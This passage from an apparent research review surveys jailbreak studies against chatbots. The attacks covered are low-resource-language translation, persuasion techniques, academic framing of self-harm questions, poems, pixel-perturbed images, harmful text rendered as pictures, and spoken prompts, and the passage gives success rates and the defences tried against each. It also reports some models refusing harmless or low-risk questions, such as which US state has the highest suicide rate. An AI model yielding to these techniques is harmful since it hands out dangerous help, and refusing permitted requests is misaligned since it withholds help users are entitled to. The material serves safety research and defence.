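Yong and colleagues illustrated their attack with only the opening of GPT-4's reply to a bomb-making request in Scots Gaelic. For *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly, Lu and colleagues sent the same request to the same version of GPT-4 three times and printed the full replies. GPT-4 complied every time, in words much like the published opening, but gave only generic advice to plan, gather materials, assemble and test, with nothing useful about explosives. Souly and colleagues found that the attack's outputs were generally vacuous or incoherent.

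They proposed a score that counts usefulness as well as compliance:

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here *refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A language model rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5, and each rating is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If a reply complies but gets 2 out of 5 on both scales, each rating becomes 0.25 and the reply scores 0.25, while a method that checks only for refusals would count it as a full success. Souly and colleagues had people rate 1,361 replies to 17 kinds of attack, including translation. Compared with those ratings, searching for refusal phrases overrated the replies by an average of 0.48 on the 0-to-1 scale, while the new score was off by 0.01.

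In the first version of the paper, Souly and colleagues also measured how much worse GPT-4 performs in these languages. They gave it multiple-choice exam questions, which it had no reason to refuse. It got 78% right in English and under 50% when they translated the questions into Zulu or Hmong. Some of that drop may come from translation errors, but an attacker's translated requests would contain such errors too. Dolphin, an open model trained not to refuse, scored close to zero on harmful requests in Zulu because it couldn't understand them.

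The replication confirms that GPT-4 failed to refuse, but it undermines the use of 43% or 79% as a measure of how often an attacker got real help. Yong and colleagues' guidelines asked for at least one applicable step, but a reply telling the user to collect materials could meet that standard and still be worthless. They had also noticed that AIM's answers were more detailed. The replication is limited because it reprinted replies to a single request and didn't regrade all 520. The fall in exam scores to under 50% also leaves room for some competent answers.

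A model's poor command of a language protects people only until the model improves. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, argue that multilingual ability has grown faster than safety training, which still concentrates on dominant languages. If so, newer models could give specific answers to harmful requests that got vague ones in 2023, even if they refuse just as often.

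### What OpenAI and other developers changed

Yong and colleagues told OpenAI about the attack before they published it. The public account of OpenAI's response is second-hand. BGR's *ChatGPT 'Hack' That Used Uncommon Languages To Get Banned Info*, citing The Register, reports that the company agreed to consider the paper. OpenAI hadn't answered ITPro's request for comment when the site published *Jailbreaking ChatGPT*.

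BGR's reporter sent ChatGPT a bomb-making request in Scots Gaelic, got a refusal, and concluded that OpenAI seemed to have fixed the problem. The Register had earlier received a partly nonsensical reply to the same wording. A single refusal is weak evidence of a fix, because GPT-4 had already rejected 45% of the Scots Gaelic requests in Yong's test. The compliant replies that Souly and colleagues received don't show that BGR was wrong either, because they came from the dated June 2023 version, while OpenAI can change the model and filters behind ChatGPT at any time.

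OpenAI announced a better-documented change on 26 September 2024, almost a year after the paper. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced a new safety classifier built on GPT-4o, for a free service that checks text and images for harmful content. OpenAI tested it in 40 languages against the previous classifier and reported these gains:

| Languages | Reported improvement |
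|---|---|
| All 40, overall | 42% |
| Low-resource languages such as Khmer and Swati | 70% |
| Telugu | 6.4 times |
| Bengali | 5.6 times |
| Marathi | 4.6 times |

The announcement's chart scores classifiers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for separating harmful from harmless text more accurately. If the multiples refer to that score, the old classifier can't have scored above about 0.16 in Telugu, which has about 80 million native speakers. The new classifier did better in Spanish, Chinese and several other languages than the old one did in English. It improved on the old one in 98% of the languages tested.

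The new classifier should catch harmful text that nobody has published before, as well as known examples. But it protects only the applications whose developers choose to use it, and it doesn't change how GPT-4 itself responds to a request in Zulu. OpenAI ran the test internally. It credited no outside study in its announcement, so only the timing and the subject connect the announcement to Yong or Deng. OpenAI also had its own commercial reasons to improve a moderation service that worked badly outside English.

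Better training data can help a classifier, as it helped Deng's fine-tuned ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* reports that adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples to an earlier version's training data raised its score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. That result is for hateful content in general, not particular languages, but synthetic examples are an obvious way to cover languages in which real ones are scarce.

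OpenAI also widened its testing before release. It worked with more than 100 outside testers on GPT-4o, according to the model's system card. They came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages. Yong and colleagues had called for this kind of multilingual testing. But these figures don't show which languages the testers used to attack the model, or how often it refused in any language.

In *Aya Model* (2024), the researchers who built Aya, an open model that follows instructions in many languages, cite both Yong and Deng for the finding that models made safe only in English can still produce unsafe answers in other languages. They conclude that their own safety tests and safeguards need to cover as many languages as possible. They excluded professional-level jailbreaks and described their results as a first, incomplete impression. Even so, this is direct evidence that the two papers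 influenced a developer, which OpenAI's announcement doesn't provide.

### How much of the gap remains?

A test from September 2026 appears to show a large improvement. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, harmful requests in English and in machine translation into five other languages. They counted 75 requests per language, excluding 25 about copyright that measured capability instead of safety. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 in 375 attempts (9.3%) in the other languages, ranging from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. The researchers compared this with Yong's 79% and called the drop consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training.

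The 79% and 9.3% figures aren't comparable. For the 79%, a request counted as broken if any of four languages worked, while the 9.3% is an average over single languages. Counted Yong's way, the 2026 result would lie between 11% and 47%, depending on how much the successes overlapped. Meta also released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, nine months after Yong's paper, so the model can't reflect two more years of training. Bengali, which appears in all three studies, shows little sign of a fall, with rates of 13.3% and 12.7% on GPT-4 in 2023 and 10.7% on Llama. The models and judges differ, so these numbers don't establish a trend, but they do show that the large drop comes mainly from the choice of languages and the way of counting.

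In an earlier test, the same Llama model did far worse in Yoruba, a language spoken mainly in Nigeria. For *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), researchers translated 572 harmful requests into each test language, translated the replies back into English, and had another model judge them. Llama complied with 82.9% of the Yoruba requests, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, with 74.9%. In the 2026 test, at most eight of the 75 Yoruba requests got unsafe answers.

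Meta can't have repaired the model between the two tests, because both groups used the same published version. The requests, translation and judges all differed. The 2025 study measured compliance, while the 2026 study used a classifier that labels replies safe or unsafe. One possible explanation is that the classifier labeled vague but compliant replies as safe, the problem Souly and colleagues identified. The measured gap between English and Yoruba on a single model may therefore range from about 10 to about 80 percentage points, depending largely on what counts as a failure.

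Classifiers can have the same weakness as the models they protect. The 2026 researchers cite recent work in which English-centred safety filters became much less accurate once testers had fully adapted the prompts to African languages.

Governments have also begun testing whether safeguards hold across languages, and an international network of government AI institutes published a joint exercise on this in February 2025. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as leaders, alongside Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea. According to *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, training and testing centred on English may leave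 gaps in other languages, a concern Yong and colleagues had also raised.

The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages that included Kiswahili, Farsi, Malay and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 translated prompts on subjects such as violent crime, privacy and jailbreaking. An AI judge assessed the responses, and human annotators checked its assessments. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) presents the exercise mainly as a way to develop common testing methods and treats the results as secondary. The exercise is therefore better evidence that governments now take the problem seriously than of how large the problem is.

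Some participants had more control over the test than others. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on its own platform, while Kenya annotated the Kiswahili replies and wrote the analysis of them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) objects that Kenya didn't choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation, and found no record that it had the right to do so.

None of the tests from 2025 and 2026 described here included ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. As of February 2026, OpenAI's list of 59 languages that ChatGPT supports included no Celtic languages, though the chatbot can read and write Scottish Gaelic. A company that tested only the languages on such a list would miss Scottish Gaelic, in which 43% of Yong's requests got past GPT-4's safeguards.

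## Does ordinary persuasion work on a chatbot, and can it be patched?

A filter can look for unusual text, such as a request in Zulu or one with a computed suffix, but persuasion uses ordinary sentences. The attacker gives a reason for asking, claims a profession, appeals to sympathy or asks for a smaller favour first. Some defences against suffixes measure perplexity, which is how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Jumbled suffixes score high, while persuasive requests score low, like normal conversation. Honest users also explain why they are asking, so a filter can't treat an explanation as a warning sign.

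Persuasion also takes no technical skill. One Reddit user got a bomb recipe out of a chatbot with an emotional appeal known as the "grandma exploit." The method takes advantage of the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described.

### Forty techniques from social science

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested persuasion on a large scale in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. They drew on research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing to list 40 techniques in 13 groups, ranging from logical appeals and expert endorsement to threats and false promises. They then used OpenAI's fine-tuning API to train GPT-3.5 to rewrite a blunt request with any named technique. The first training set had only 120 examples, three for each technique, all of them rewrites of the same request. The trained model could still rewrite requests on other subjects, and about 93%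 of its versions applied the intended technique.

In the first experiment, GPT-3.5 was also the target. The researchers took 42 harmful requests from 14 categories in OpenAI's usage policies and used each technique to write 20 versions of each request, for a total of 33,600 prompts. GPT-4 scored the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. GPT-3.5 blocked all 42 plain requests, but some of the persuasive prompts succeeded in every category. Fraud and illegal activity were the easiest categories to break. Logical appeals and claims of authority succeeded more than 60% of the time in some categories, while threats did poorly. The best technique varied with the subject, so Zeng and colleagues concluded that developers couldn't solve the problem by blocking particular techniques.

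The second experiment copied an attacker who learns from experience. The researchers retrained the rewriting model on 230 prompts that had worked, then used it on 50 requests drawn from the set that Zou and colleagues had released. In each round they tried all 40 techniques, each in a new conversation, and stopped at the first success. These are the percentages of requests that each attack broke:

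| Model | Persuasion, up to 3 rounds | Adversarial suffixes, 3 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68 | 16 |
| GPT-3.5 | 86 | 86 |
| GPT-4 | 88 | 0 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 2 | 0 | 4 |

With up to ten rounds, persuasion worked on 92% of requests to Llama 2 and GPT-4 and 94% of requests to GPT-3.5. Suffixes had a 0% success rate on GPT-4, so whatever stopped them did not stop persuasion. Zeng and colleagues thought the suffixes probably failed because of defences that OpenAI had added after the 2023 paper. Poor transfer could also explain the failure, since Meade and colleagues saw little transfer to GPT-4 either.

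Three rounds allow up to 120 prompts per request, and ten rounds allow 400. If every prompt had the same independent chance of success, a 1.8% chance would produce GPT-4's 88% success rate in three rounds. Repetition also increases the effect of the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly gave the top score to one reply in 200, then 120 prompts would produce a false success on 45% of requests. None of the 12,000 replies from the two Claude models got the top score, which is some reassurance. But a flat refusal is easier to judge than a vague answer, so the GPT figures could still include errors.

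Zeng and colleagues told Meta and OpenAI about their results before publishing, and warned readers that the prompts in the paper might no longer work. They kept the rewriting model private. They thought the risk of a mass attack was fairly low, because most people find it hard to write a successful persuasive prompt without training.

### Seven principles, with controls

Zeng's experiments can't show how much of the effect came from persuasion and how much from rewording the request many times. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) used matched controls to separate the two in *Call Me A Jerk*. The group, based mainly at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, included Ethan Mollick and the psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose seven principles of persuasion it tested.

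The researchers asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, either to insult the user or to explain how to synthesise lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. Each persuasive prompt had a control of similar length, tone and context that left out or neutralised the persuasive cue. In the test of authority, for example, the persuasive version mentioned a famous AI developer and the control mentioned an unknown person with no knowledge of AI. In the test of commitment, the model first carried out a milder version of the request. The researchers ran 1,000 conversations for each combination of request, persuasion principle and version, 28,000 in all, and another language model judged whether GPT-4o mini had complied.

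Persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0% on average. In May 2026 the same group published a larger test on newer models, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. The table gives compliance rates in percent, with the control first and the persuasive version second:

| Principle | Insult, GPT-4o mini | Lidocaine, GPT-4o mini | Six regulated substances, three 2026-study models |
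|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9 → 72.4 | 4.7 → 95.2 | 25 → 35 |
| Commitment | 18.8 → 100.0 | 0.7 → 100.0 | 47 → 83 |
| Liking | 28.3 → 49.6 | 99.9 → 99.6 | 19 → 26 |
| Reciprocity | 12.2 → 22.5 | 85.4 → 92.3 | 24 → 31 |
| Scarcity | 13.2 → 85.1 | 47.9 → 77.0 | 54 → 63 |
| Social proof | 90.4 → 95.8 | 1.0 → 17.5 | 57 → 76 |
| Unity (shared identity) | 2.1 → 46.5 | 29.6 → 54.2 | 23 → 45 |
| All | 28.1 → 67.4 | 38.5 → 76.5 | 35.3 → 51.3 |

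In the lidocaine control prompts, which had no persuasive cue, compliance ranged from 0.7% to 99.9% depending on the neutral wording around the question. The 33.3% average therefore depends heavily on which control prompts the researchers wrote. This variation also helps explain why the principles can't be ranked by strength, as Meincke and colleagues caution. The exception was commitment, which was the most reliable principle when they added three more insults and two more drugs. Across that larger set, the average effect of persuasion fell from 39 percentage points to 28.

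Persuasion worked less well in a pilot on GPT-4o, the larger model in the family, where it increased compliance in only half of the cases. In the rest, GPT-4o already complied or refused so consistently that persuasion could change little.

The 2026 study ran 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with step-by-step reasoning turned on. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 6% of requests about one steroid when they came from a stranger and 66% when they came from the user's sister, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

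The study's 51.3% rate doesn't apply to requests that models refuse every time. The researchers picked substances that the models had sometimes refused and sometimes explained in a pilot, because persuasion can't change an answer that never varies. The rate also includes partial answers, which might name the ingredients but leave out quantities and temperatures, as Dolan (2026) explains in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*.

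The 16-percentage-point increase is much smaller than the 39 points in the 2025 study, but the models, requests and grading all changed, so the difference doesn't measure progress. Better evidence comes from Meincke and Shapiro, who told Dolan that newer models comply far less often if they detect an obvious tactic, so the team had to make its cues less conspicuous. This suggests that newer models resist crude persuasion better, whether or not any company trained them to. Meincke doubts that the problem will ever disappear completely, "given the nature of the technology".

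### Self-harm questions with an academic frame

Annika Schoene, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, and Cansu Canca, an ethicist there, studied a case in which the person at risk could be the user. For their 2025 paper, *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'*, they wrote two conversation scripts, one about self-harm and one about suicide. In each, the fictional user first stated an intention to harm themselves. Later messages presented the same questions as academic or hypothetical, but the user never took back the original statement.

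They tried the scripts on six chatbots. Perplexity AI and the paid version of ChatGPT-4o failed both the self-harm test and the suicide test. Gemini Flash 2.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed only the self-harm test. Pi, a chatbot from a smaller company, and the free version of ChatGPT-4o passed both. In the worst cases, the chatbots gave detailed information tailored to the fictional user, and a practising doctor confirmed that it could lead to lethal harm.

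The pass-or-fail scores hide large differences. Claude failed the self-harm test, but Schoene and Canca write that it never went beyond high-level academic information and listed no explicit methods. They say in the introduction that five of the six models failed at least one test, but their results show four. The paid and free versions of ChatGPT-4o got opposite results. The paper gives no success rates over repeated runs, so the difference could come from different safeguards or from random variation in replies.

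News reports conflict on how the companies responded. Schoene and Canca told OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity about their findings before publishing. On 31 July 2025, the university's news service, Northeastern Global News, reported in *New Northeastern research raises concerns over AI's handling of suicide-related questions* (2025) that repeated attempts to contact the companies had produced only automated acknowledgements. Two days later, The Star reported in *AIs gave scarily specific self-harm advice to users expressing suicidal intent* (2025), reprinted from the Los Angeles Times, that the developers had changed their models so that the researchers' prompts no longer worked. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company was working with mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's responses, but didn't mention a specific fix.

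Both accounts could be true, because a company can change a model without answering an email. But the newspaper didn't describe a test or say which companies had made changes. A version of the research paper dated 10 September still described the problems as "in the process of being resolved". At most, the newspaper's account is evidence that companies blocked only the specific prompts the researchers had used.

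About a year after their first study, Schoene and Canca tested eight chatbots on 16 mental health conditions in hundreds of conversations, as reported in Northeastern Global News' *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*. Most models now resisted repeated attempts to elicit harmful answers about suicide and self-harm, but they often gave detailed and potentially harmful information on other subjects, such as eating disorders and substance use. The latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each had a failure rate of 81% on the sensitive questions. Claude was the safest overall, and xAI's Grok did as well as Claude Sonnet. Failures were more likely when the researchers hid the user's intent, for instance by posing as a novelist.

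The companies had therefore strengthened protection for two topics, but the technique still worked on others. That change may have had causes other than the 2025 paper. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had guided him towards his death. OpenAI called the death tragic and denied responsibility. In October it announced progress on conversations of this kind and credited mental health experts. The companies didn't reply to the researchers or the university's reporters about the second study, so no evidence links the improvement to Northeastern's findings.

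Other researchers also found that chatbots were protected against direct questions but not indirect ones. Mpathic, a Seattle company, had clinicians design tests of six major models. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or built up over a long conversation, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

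### Harmful requests written as poems

A poem gives the model no reason to comply, but it can still get past refusal training. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) put harmful requests into verse and sent each in a single message to 25 commercial and open-weight models. Hand-written poems succeeded 62% of the time on average. Poems that a language model wrote from prose requests, using a standard instruction, succeeded about 43% of the time. Both rates were well above the rates for similar requests in prose. The attacks worked on subjects including weapons, manipulation and hacking.

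Success rates varied widely between companies. Some providers' models had rates above 90%, so others must have been well below the 62% average. The hand-written poems were also curated, and picking good poems raises the rate. The 43% rate is a fairer estimate of what an attacker with little effort or skill could expect, since a program can turn any request into verse.

Mismatched generalisation is the most likely explanation. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025), a follow-up on Portuguese verse, links its results to this explanation, which comes from Wei and colleagues, and argues that safeguards fail to recognise harmful intent outside plain instructional prose. Rewriting a request in the past tense works in a similar way. If this is right, poetry may be easier to fix than persuasion. A developer could add harmful requests in verse to the refusal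 training, along with harmless poems so that the model didn't learn to refuse poetry in general. A training set of persuasive requests is harder to build, because the honest and dishonest versions of a message can be identical.

### What a fix would cost

Zeng and colleagues measured this cost on GPT-4. They compared defences by how often persuasion still succeeded within ten rounds and by the model's score on MT-bench, a ten-point test of general usefulness:

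| Defence | Attack success rate | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 8.97 |
| Reword the user's message before answering | 60% | 7.99 |
| Instruct the model to resist persuasion | 38% | 8.85 |
| Reduce the message to its core request, using a trained summariser | 2% | 6.65 |

The summariser nearly eliminated the attack by removing the persuasion, which left a blunt request that GPT-4 refused. But it also lowered the quality of ordinary answers, presumably because it removed details that the user needed. The added instruction had little effect on ordinary answers, but it still left more than a third of the requests open to attack. It worked better on GPT-3.5, where it cut the attack's success rate from 94% to 12%.

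A chatbot that refuses whole subjects is hard to persuade, but it is of little use to a student, a journalist or a worried parent. In October 2024, researchers from RAND, Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, 404 Media reported. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that no chatbot had answered the very high-risk questions, but that Gemini generally hadn't answered even low-risk ones, such as which US state has the highest suicide rate. TIME quoted a warning from Schoene and Canca that very strict safeguards would "inevitably conflict with many legitimate use-cases".

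Schoene and Canca proposed a narrower fix. Once a user has disclosed an intention to cause serious harm, the safeguard should stay on and be much harder to override, even if the user later changes the subject or claims to be a researcher. This should produce few false positives, because it affects only people who have made such a disclosure. They pointed out that it would not stop someone who starts with the pretext. They also suggested limiting some functions according to the user's credentials, which would be a product change.

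The difference between models is the strongest evidence that developers can make a chatbot more resistant to persuasion without making it less useful. With the same prompts and judge, persuasion succeeded on 88% of requests to GPT-4 and none to either Claude model. Zeng and colleagues suspected that the difference came from Anthropic's method of training models on feedback from other AI models, but they had no way to check. They also didn't measure how many harmless requests Claude refused, which matters because Wei and colleagues had found that an earlier Claude model refused a harmless question simply because it came with a jailbreak prompt.

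This resistance does not extend to every form of persuasion or to every model from one company. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested a sales technique in which someone asks for too much, is turned down, and then asks for less. The 60 test questions asked for a negative opinion about a type of real institution. Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of them when asked directly and 65.8% after it had refused a more extreme version. The same approach lowered the rate from 58.8% to 43.3% on GPT-5.6 Sol and from 24.7% to 1.7% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also lowered the rate on Claude Haiku 4.5, from 29.8% to 13.8%, even though commitment and unity had worked on that model in the Wharton study.

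Jordan had chosen questions that Opus 5 sometimes refused, none of which sought dangerous instructions. On requests from public safety benchmarks, the technique did not significantly increase compliance in any of the six models tested, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 percentage points. The difference seems to be what the user would receive. Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, as requests for an explanation of the same topic, and the models answered 263 of them every time.

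## Were images and speech easier ways in than text?

Attacks that use translations, poems or persuasive stories reach a chatbot as typed text, the form that most refusal training covers. From 2023, companies also let users upload pictures and speak to their chatbots. Outside researchers then tested whether a model that refused a typed request would also refuse the same request in a picture or a recording.

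A chatbot that accepts pictures usually has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a connector, which converts those numbers into a form the language model can use. Developers of open models often attach these parts to a language model that has already had its refusal training. The combined system learns to read pictures but may never have been trained to refuse harmful requests inside them, which is another case of mismatched generalisation.

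Pictures also give an attacker finer control than words do. The suffix search by Zou and colleagues had to replace whole tokens, but a picture's colour values can be changed in small steps. An attacker with white-box access can therefore follow the gradient directly and adjust thousands of values at once, often without visibly changing the picture.

### Images changed pixel by pixel

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, tested this kind of image on Google's chatbot in September 2023. They couldn't see Bard's weights, so they altered each image until three public image encoders produced very different numbers for it:

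$$\max_{x}\ \sum_{i=1}^{3}\lVert f_i(x)-f_i(x_{\text{original}})\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert x-x_{\text{original}}\rVert_\infty\le\tfrac{16}{255}$$

Here *x* is the altered image and each $f_i$ is an encoder. The constraint limits the change in any colour value to 16 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Bard misidentified the main object in 22 of 100 altered images and in none of the originals. For example, it described a panda's face as a painting of a woman's face. The same images misled GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures, 45% of the time and Baidu's ERNIE Bot 86% of the time. Microsoft's Bing Chat got 26% wrong and rejected another 30%.

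These are mistakes in describing a picture, not jailbreaks. The tests of Bard's image filters came closer to jailbreaks. One filter rejected photographs of faces, and the other rejected violent, bloody or pornographic images. Altered photographs got past the face filter 4% of the time in one collection and 8% in another, and doubling the permitted change raised these rates to 7% and 38%. The other filter missed 36 of 100 altered images. Getting past a filter gains an attacker little beyond a description of a picture that Bard should have declined to discuss. Dong and colleagues don't mention reporting the attacks to Google or hearing back, so nothing connects their work to any later change in Bard.

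Getting a harmful answer out of a model with an altered image turned out to be much harder without access to its weights. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, attacked and tested more than 40 open models. They adjusted one image to make harmful answers as likely as possible across many requests:

$$\mathcal{L}(\text{image})=-\sum_{n}\sum_{m}\log p_m\big(r_n\mid q_n,\ \text{image}\big)$$

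An image optimized to draw harmful answers to harmful requests always jailbroke the model used to make it, in under 500 steps, whether or not that model had had safety training. It did almost nothing to other models, even those that shared an image encoder or a language model with the first. One image could jailbreak eight models at once in about as many steps as it took to jailbreak one, but it failed on every model outside the eight.

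An image made to attack one model worked on others only if they were nearly identical to it. Schaeffer and colleagues built four models from identical starting parts and overlapping training data, then made an attack image using one of them. Claude 3 Opus scored the replies for how harmful and useful they were. The score was about 87.5% on the attacked model and 40% to 60% on the other three, compared with about 15% without the attack. Further training also weakened the attack, and an image made after a model's first pass through the training data had little effect on that model after its third. Attackers who could use eight close relatives of a model did nearly as well as those who had the model itself, but outsiders have no close relatives of ChatGPT or Gemini to use.

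Dong's images did transfer to commercial chatbots, probably because the attack was easier. The images only had to distort how the chatbot perceived them, and Dong and colleagues suggest that image encoders resemble one another more than language models do. When the researchers instead tried to make open models produce a chosen false description, the attack's success rate on Bard fell from 22% to 10%.

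Schaeffer and colleagues didn't claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible, and later work supports their caution. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports images that work across requests and models. It attributes the earlier failures to a search that fitted each image too closely to the model used to make it, and improves transfer by restricting how the image can change and smoothing the search. The 2024 failures therefore didn't come from a safeguard that developers had built, and companies can't count on them to last.

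### Requests written inside pictures

*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) describes a much simpler attack that needs no gradients. The researchers turned harmful requests into pictures of text and sent each with a harmless typed message asking the model to complete what the picture showed. They wrote 500 questions on ten forbidden topics, tried each one five times on six open models, and read all the replies themselves. The average attack success rate was 82.5%, compared with 44.8% for the typed questions.

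The average understates the effect on models with good refusal training. A model built on Llama 2 gave forbidden answers to 23.8% of questions when they were typed and 82.6% when they were shown as images. On a model whose language component had little safety training, the rate rose only from 83.4% to 85.2%, because it already refused few typed questions. Three of the ten topics were requests for expert advice, which the Llama 2 model often answered even when they were typed. On the other seven, its rate rose from 5% to 77%.

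To test whether the picture itself mattered or only the wording, Gong and colleagues also typed out everything in the picture and its accompanying message for a smaller set of 50 questions. The typed version succeeded on 60%, 30% and 0% of questions with three models, while the pictured version succeeded on 92%, 90% and 82%. In two of these models, harmful and harmless questions produced clearly different internal states when typed, but overlapping ones when pictured. The models could read the words in the picture, but those words usually didn't trigger a refusal.

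OpenAI had expected this kind of attack. Its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) came out on 25 September, before FigStep, and cites earlier academic work on image jailbreaks. It describes software that reads any words in an uploaded picture and a moderation system that scores them as if the user had typed them. OpenAI also trained the model on requests in which a picture replaced a harmful word, such as a knife for "kill". After that training, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice in OpenAI's tests. The model and the added safeguards together refused every request in a set of screenshots, which was OpenAI's target.

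FigStep succeeded less often on GPT-4V than on the open models, and Gong and colleagues credit the text check for much of the difference. They then built a variant that made the words harder for the check to recognise as harmful. These are the percentages of the 50 questions that each version broke:

| Model | Typed question | Question in a picture | Variant aimed at the text check |
|---|---|---|---|
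| GPT-4V | 18 | 34 | 70 |
| GPT-4o | 28 | 48 | 62 |

The 34% figure for GPT-4V came from a test that allowed ten tries per question. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's perfect score on screenshots, unless the neutral typed message or the choice of questions made a large difference. An experiment with other tools suggests one reason such checks fail is that reading the words in a picture is easier than recognising the request as dangerous. Text-recognition software found the words in 89% of FigStep pictures, but OpenAI's moderation service rated only 30% of the extracted text as harmful.

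Gong and colleagues told OpenAI about the attack before submitting the paper, and they report no response. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was still vulnerable to both versions. The difference in success rate between typed questions and questions shown as images was 16 percentage points on GPT-4V and 20 on GPT-4o. The variant succeeded on four fewer of the 50 questions on GPT-4o than on GPT-4V, too small a drop to count as a fix. OpenAI's text check targeted the whole technique, not just published examples, but it made the attack harder without stopping it.

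Telling the model to watch for harmful text in pictures didn't solve the problem either. When Gong and colleagues added such an instruction to three open models, the attack's success rate fell from 90% to 80% on one and from 82% to 64% on another, but stayed at 92% on the third.

### Speaking to ChatGPT

In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could converse aloud using GPT-4o, a model trained to process sound directly. That month, Shen, Wu and colleagues tested the voice mode in the ChatGPT phone app for *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o* (2024). Their 30 test questions covered six forbidden subjects. They played recordings from a laptop about 10 centimetres from the phone, running around 1,000 conversations by hand and judging every reply themselves.

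Questions spoken without a jailbreak succeeded 23% of the time, at the same rate in each of three synthetic voices. Five popular typed jailbreaks succeeded only 3% of the time when read aloud. They took nearly three minutes to speak on average, and ChatGPT sometimes started answering at a pause, before it had heard the question. It also refused most of these jailbreaks even when the question was harmless, such as one plus one. Shen and colleagues suspected a hidden safeguard that recognises known jailbreaks. If they were right, the safeguard worked on speech as well as text, but also blocked harmless questions.

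They then wrote three short fictional framings that took about eight seconds to say. These raised the success rate to 78%, and one of them worked 73% of the time in Chinese. But the experiment probably tested text jailbreaks delivered by microphone, not GPT-4o's own processing of speech. As Willison (2024) explained in *ChatGPT in "4o" mode is not running the new features yet*, the app's voice mode still used a separate model, Whisper, to turn the user's speech into text. GPT-4o read that text, and another model spoke its answer. Shen's experiment showed that fiction could get past GPT-4o's refusals, as role play had with earlier models, but it couldn't show what would happen once the model processed audio directly.

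OpenAI hadn't yet released that feature. In late June it delayed even a small trial by a month, partly to improve "the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content", according to a company post that 9to5Google (2024) reproduced. It also cited the user experience and preparing its infrastructure for millions of users. Shen and colleagues had told the company about their results, which the post doesn't mention. OpenAI's outside testers had been working on GPT-4o since early March, before Shen's paper, so the company already had other reasons to look for these problems.

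OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) describes its safeguards for speech. The existing moderation classifier reads transcripts of the user's speech and the model's replies, and blocks certain high-severity categories. OpenAI also converted its text safety tests into synthetic speech to see whether the model would still refuse. Refusals mostly carried over, with 95% of replies rated not unsafe for text and 93% for speech. OpenAI then tested 27 English voices from speakers in many countries and found no difference in safety behaviour between them.

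Other changes dealt with risks that typed text doesn't have. GPT-4o could imitate a voice from a short clip, and in rare cases during testing it copied the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI restricted it to a few preset voices and added a classifier that stops the conversation if the voice deviates from the preset one. In internal tests the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, but it also cut off some harmless conversations, especially in languages other than English. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse to identify people by voice, which raised correct refusals from 83% to 98%. OpenAI made these product and training changes before the full release, and they would stop new attempts of the same kind.

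OpenAI acknowledged that poor sound quality, background noise, echoes and interruptions seemed to make the model's safeguards less reliable, and it hadn't fixed this weakness. It called the evidence anecdotal and gave no rates.

### The same requests typed, pictured and spoken

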